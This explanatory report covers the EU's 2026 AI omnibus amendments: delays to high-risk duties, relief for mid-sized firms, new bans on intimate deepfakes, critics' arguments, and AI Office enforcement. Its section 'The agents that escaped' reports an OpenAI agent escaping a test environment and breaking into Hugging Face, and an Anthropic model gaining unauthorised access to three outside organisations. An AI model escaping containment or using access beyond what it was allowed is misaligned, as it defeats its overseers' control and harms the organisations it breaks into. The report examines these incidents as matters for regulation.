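The Act already made allowances for small and medium-sized firms. The omnibus extends several of them to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that category but have fewer than 750 employees. They may use a simplified form for technical documentation and now face lower fines for most breaches. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is normally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap it is now whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million instead of €15 million. The Commission had wanted the same relief for breaches of the Act's outright bans, but the final law does not include it.

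On three other duties, Parliament and the Council went less far than the Commission had asked:

- **AI literacy.** The original Act told companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training. Under the final law companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.
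- **Registration.** A company may conclude that its system, although used in a high-risk area, performs only a minor task and so is not high-risk. The Commission wanted to stop listing such systems in the EU's public database. They stay in it, but companies no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.
- **Sensitive data.** Testing a system for discrimination can require data on matters such as ethnic origin or health. The Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose, and the omnibus extends the permission to companies that use those systems and to other AI. Parliament and the Council restored the condition that the use be "strictly necessary", which the Commission had weakened to "necessary". Companies must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data will not do, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

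The largest concession to manufacturers was that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to industrial machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has yet to write them, so it is not clear whether machine makers will face lighter rules. Medical devices, toys and lifts remain under the Act, but the Commission can limit duties that duplicate equally protective product law. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a lift more energy-efficient, unless its failure would endanger people.

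### Where the law became stricter

The omnibus gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The office now has sole charge of AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and banks. The Commission had planned to define the office's powers itself later, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law. Officials can inspect premises, order companies to open their systems for examination, and impose fines. The Commission estimated in its proposal that the new work would take 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could move from other jobs.

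The Commission's proposal did not include the new bans. One covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system designed to produce either. It also may not sell a general image generator without adequate safeguards if users can predictably make it produce such material. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

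Euronews attributes the ban partly to fake intimate images of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that spread in early May 2026. The images may have added urgency, but Parliament had already voted for a ban in March. Agence Europe mentions the scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which fits the dates better.

### What a maker of CV-screening software owes

Consider a company with 60 employees that sells software for ranking job applications. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, as the full text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Because ranking applicants means profiling them, the company cannot claim that its system performs only a minor task. Under the old law, a product launched in August 2026 would have needed:

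- a process for managing risks, and checks of the training data for bias;
- technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions for employers;
- a design that lets a recruiter understand and override the ranking, with adequate accuracy and security;
- a quality-management system, a self-assessment of compliance and an entry in the EU database;
- monitoring after the sale, and reports of serious incidents to the authorities.

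None of these duties now apply to the company until 2 December 2027. Until then, it must support its staff's AI literacy and respect the Act's bans. If the product includes a chatbot that questions applicants, the company must tell them they are talking to a machine. It may use data on ethnic origin to test its rankings for bias, under the strict conditions above, but the Act does not yet require it to do so. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law apply throughout.

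The launch date may matter more to this company than the length of the delay. The high-risk rules do not cover a design that was on the market before they start, unless the maker later changes it significantly. The delay moves the cutoff for this exemption from August 2026 to the start of December 2027, and the company may keep selling new copies of any design launched before then. The exemption has no end date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How long a product stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change, because software companies update their products all the time.

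### Why the Commission changed its mind

The best-documented reason for the delay is that the standards were late. Companies would have had to meet the rules in August 2026, at least four months before the full standards were likely to be ready, and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them. These problems justified some delay, but they do not explain why the rules could not start six months after the standards, as the Commission first proposed. The changes to fines for mid-sized firms and to the wording of the literacy duty came instead from the wider campaign to cut companies' costs.

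Industry lobbying pushed in the same direction. Companies asked for a pause in a July letter, were refused, and got much of what they wanted by the following summer. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". But the companies did not get a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers. European manufacturers and software firms gained more, and many of the letter's signatories were European manufacturers. The timing doesn't show how much the letter itself influenced the Commission, which was hearing the same complaints in its own consultations.

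The case for American pressure is weaker. In Paris, Vance named the EU's data-protection law and its law on online platforms, according to the legal news site Mondaq, and the Commission proposed the omnibus nine months later. But if Washington had dictated the changes, they would probably have eased the duties of the developers of the largest models. The omnibus left those duties in place and gave the AI Office more power over the developers' products. American criticism may still have helped Europeans who already wanted lighter rules get their way.

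Virkkunen made most of the public arguments for the omnibus. She steered the simplification effort through the Commission in November 2025, and said after the May agreement that companies could "focus on building, not on paperwork", as The Next Web reports. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), she said the changes would help innovation "without lowering the bar on safety". Von der Leyen had set the direction by promising in Paris to cut red tape, but did not call for a delay to the high-risk rules in that speech. By September 2026, two months after the delay became law, she was praising the AI Act as a guardrail.

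Parliament's two lead negotiators also described the law differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, spoke of "preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the June vote. Kokalari's description fits the duties that a maker of hiring software would otherwise already have, while McNamara's fits the general-purpose model rules and the list of high-risk uses.

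### The rest of the digital omnibus

The Commission published the AI omnibus together with a second proposal on data protection, cybersecurity and the use of data, but the AI omnibus became law first because of the August deadline. The second proposal would also affect when companies may use personal data to develop AI. MoFo criticises it for letting individual countries require consent, which would leave developers with different rules across the EU. Parliament was still working on the second proposal in June 2026, along with a separate plan for digital business wallets.

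## Do critics have a case that the turn weakened AI safety?

Critics have a good case about AI that helps make everyday decisions about people, because the omnibus delayed protections and may have removed them for some products. Their case is weaker for the most capable models, because the omnibus left the duties on those models' developers in place, and within a week of its entry into force the Commission gained the power to enforce them.

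Critics mean different things by safety. Civil society groups mostly worry about people assessed using software, such as job applicants, borrowers and suspects. AI safety researchers mostly worry about severe harm from the most capable models, such as a large cyberattack or a model that its developer can no longer control. The AI Act covers the first concern mainly through its high-risk rules and the second through its rules for general-purpose models.

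### When software judges people

Civil society groups objected before the Commission published its proposal. On 11 November 2025, after a draft leaked, 127 organisations released a joint letter, according to Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus*. A later copy, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), lists 133 signatories, including trade unions, Amnesty International and the Norwegian Consumer Council. The signatories called the plans "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were referring to the whole digital package, including changes to privacy law that did not pass with the AI omnibus.

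On AI, the signatories objected to delayed penalties for selling dangerous systems. They also warned that companies could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves" from their obligations. Companies could already exempt a system themselves, so only the secrecy would be new. The Commission wanted to abolish the public register entry that revealed these exemptions.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, explained why the entry mattered. An employer can use it to check a product, and a company that must publish weak reasons risks its reputation. Without it, companies would be tempted to claim the exemption too readily. Under the final law, the public can still see who claims the exemption but not why.

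The two authorities got more of what they wanted on sensitive data, where the final law restored the "strictly necessary" test. They had less success against the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which they had opposed since 2021. They warned that delaying the start of the rules would exempt more systems.

The Commission replies that the duties are unworkable without standards and that it is postponing protection, not lowering it. The second claim is true of hiring software launched from December 2027, but not of all software launched earlier. A woman might lose out on a job in 2029 because a program ranks her low. If the program went on sale in November 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since, its maker never had to check the training data for bias. Under the old dates, the maker would have had to do so before launch, so the omnibus removed that protection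 for her altogether.

She could still sue under anti-discrimination or data-protection law, but she would need evidence of how the program ranked her. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped her obtain it. The delay and the withdrawal together leave her worse off than either would alone. But critics have not shown how common such cases will be.

The Commission has a stronger case on the standards. Even the EDPB and EDPS accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective" and not fully under the Commission's control. Virkkunen had earlier opposed a delay while insisting that standards and national authorities be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

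But "unworkable" is too strong. A company can comply without a standard, though at greater cost and legal risk, and Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are late. The lack of national authorities was a harder problem, because unenforced rules protect few people. The EDPB and EDPS suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency, which probably depend less on technical standards, but Parliament and the Council delayed the high-risk duties as a block.

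The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026, because they must now compete until December 2027 with rivals that have not done so.

The content of the standards may matter to job applicants as much as the start date, because the standards will determine in practice how accurate a hiring program must be. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are drafted (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

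### The missing impact assessment

The Commission presented the digital omnibus package as technical, but the package proposed substantive changes without a proper assessment of their effects, according to *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank. One of these changes would let companies use sensitive data to test for bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS found no specific examples of when this would be needed, either in the proposal or in the accompanying staff paper.

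An Ombudsman ruling on similar shortcuts supports the critics, although it does not cover the AI omnibus. In *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission prepared proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations by calling the proposals urgent, a term its rules do not define. It gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal.

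The Commission insisted that it had objective reasons to hurry. It promised to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions, but listed "political context" among the possible grounds for urgency. Anjinho found that too vague and still worried that urgent law-making could become the norm.

For the AI omnibus, the Commission relied instead on its claim that the changes were technical. That argument may become easier to make. In April 2026 the Commission introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which do not significantly alter a law's aims. Anjinho could not yet tell how far the usual requirements would apply to them. The AI omnibus, as the Commission described it, would probably qualify.

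Campaigners also suspect that companies have too much influence over the simplification packages. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a report for Transparency International EU, found that large companies and those with links to American interests were over-represented in consultations on the sustainability omnibus. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, has opened an inquiry into "reality checks", meetings in which the Commission asks stakeholders it chooses about obstacles in EU rules. The Commission exempts these meetings from its normal transparency rules on lobbying, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry into transparency of Commission’s ‘reality checks’ with stakeholders* (2026). Neither the report nor the inquiry shows that companies captured the AI omnibus, but both make the lack of a published assessment harder to excuse.

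An assessment could have estimated how many high-risk systems companies would launch during the delay and how many people those systems would affect. Without such figures, neither critics nor the Commission can show how large the harm is. An assessment might not have changed the outcome, though, because the delay had broad support in Parliament.

### The companies' complaint

Some companies complain instead that the EU still regulates AI too heavily. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, among others, have warned that the Act could erode Europe's competitiveness, according to The Decision Magazine's *Europe's AI Act hits its first enforcement phase*. The omnibus fell short of the two-year pause that companies requested in July 2025, because its delays were shorter and did not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

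The industry has a point that delaying a duty does not make it cheaper to meet. A medical-device maker that finds it wasteful to satisfy both the AI Act and product law will still find it wasteful in 2028, unless standards or the Commission's promised removal of overlaps reduce the work. But a company's warning does not measure the cost, and the missing impact assessment weakens the industry's case too. The Commission expected only small savings, which suggests that either the burden was modest to begin with or the omnibus removed little of it.

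Not all businesses want weaker rules, either. In July 2026 the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after an AI agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Small firms that build products on other companies' models have good reason to want strict duties for those companies.

### Enforcing the rules for the most capable models

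The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order developers to correct problems or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must address dangers including chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

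Shortly before that date, researchers and civil society organisations sent a letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve", as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. SaferAI, which works on AI risk, was among the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, thought the first three to six months would set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident before acting.

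These groups worried more about whether the Commission would enforce the law than about its requirements. They had some reason to, because the Trump administration was attacking EU digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Virkkunen's emphasis had also varied. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, she said that AI governance should move beyond safety debates to access and real-world impact, according to Mukul's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*.

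The AI Office also has few people for the job. It had 145 staff in July, according to Soares, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget, the number it had expected the office to need for its extra work under the omnibus. If the new staff all go to that work, the team watching the most capable models will not grow. The omnibus could therefore weaken protection against severe harm without changing any duty, by spreading the office's attention over many more products.

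The Commission has also struggled to gain access to the models it regulates. It waited months for Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Virkkunen had said such access would become mandatory, where necessary, from August, as Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she called the AI Act "the world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI, but the additional testing capacity she announced there is not due until 2027.

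Some outside help is already in place. In June the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

### The agents that escaped

Those incidents have become the first test of the AI Office's new powers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation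 and the monitoring of how models are used. The office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

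Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. But it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks from a model's development, sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

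The exemption covers only work before release, so a company would find it harder to rely on if the model it was testing was already on sale. The lawyers have a stronger argument for unreleased models, though the Commission could answer that the duty to address risks from development would mean little if it never applied before release. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

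If the lawyers are right, the AI Act does not cover some of the most dangerous failures, those that happen inside a laboratory before release. The exemption was already in the 2024 law, so the turn to competitiveness did not create this gap. Parliament and the Council had already approved the omnibus when OpenAI disclosed its incident in July.

### Safety conditions for gigafactories

Before the Paris summit, the European Commission said that AI factories would help align AI with "European values of trust, transparency, and ethics". This statement expresses a general aim but sets no specific requirement for bidders or users. Discussion of conditions for the gigafactories has focused mainly on funding, sovereignty and computing time for public users. The EU relies mainly on the AI Act for the safety of the models themselves.

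A gigafactory could bring a developer under the Act's strictest model rules very quickly. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

- Together the chips perform 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- They reach the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

If von der Leyen succeeds in opening these sites to many users, the AI Office may have more developers to supervise. The research exemption could also cover their models until release. But the EU will buy computing time at the gigafactories, and it could require anyone who uses that time to train a large model to test the model for safety and protect it from theft. It could do this without reopening the AI Act.
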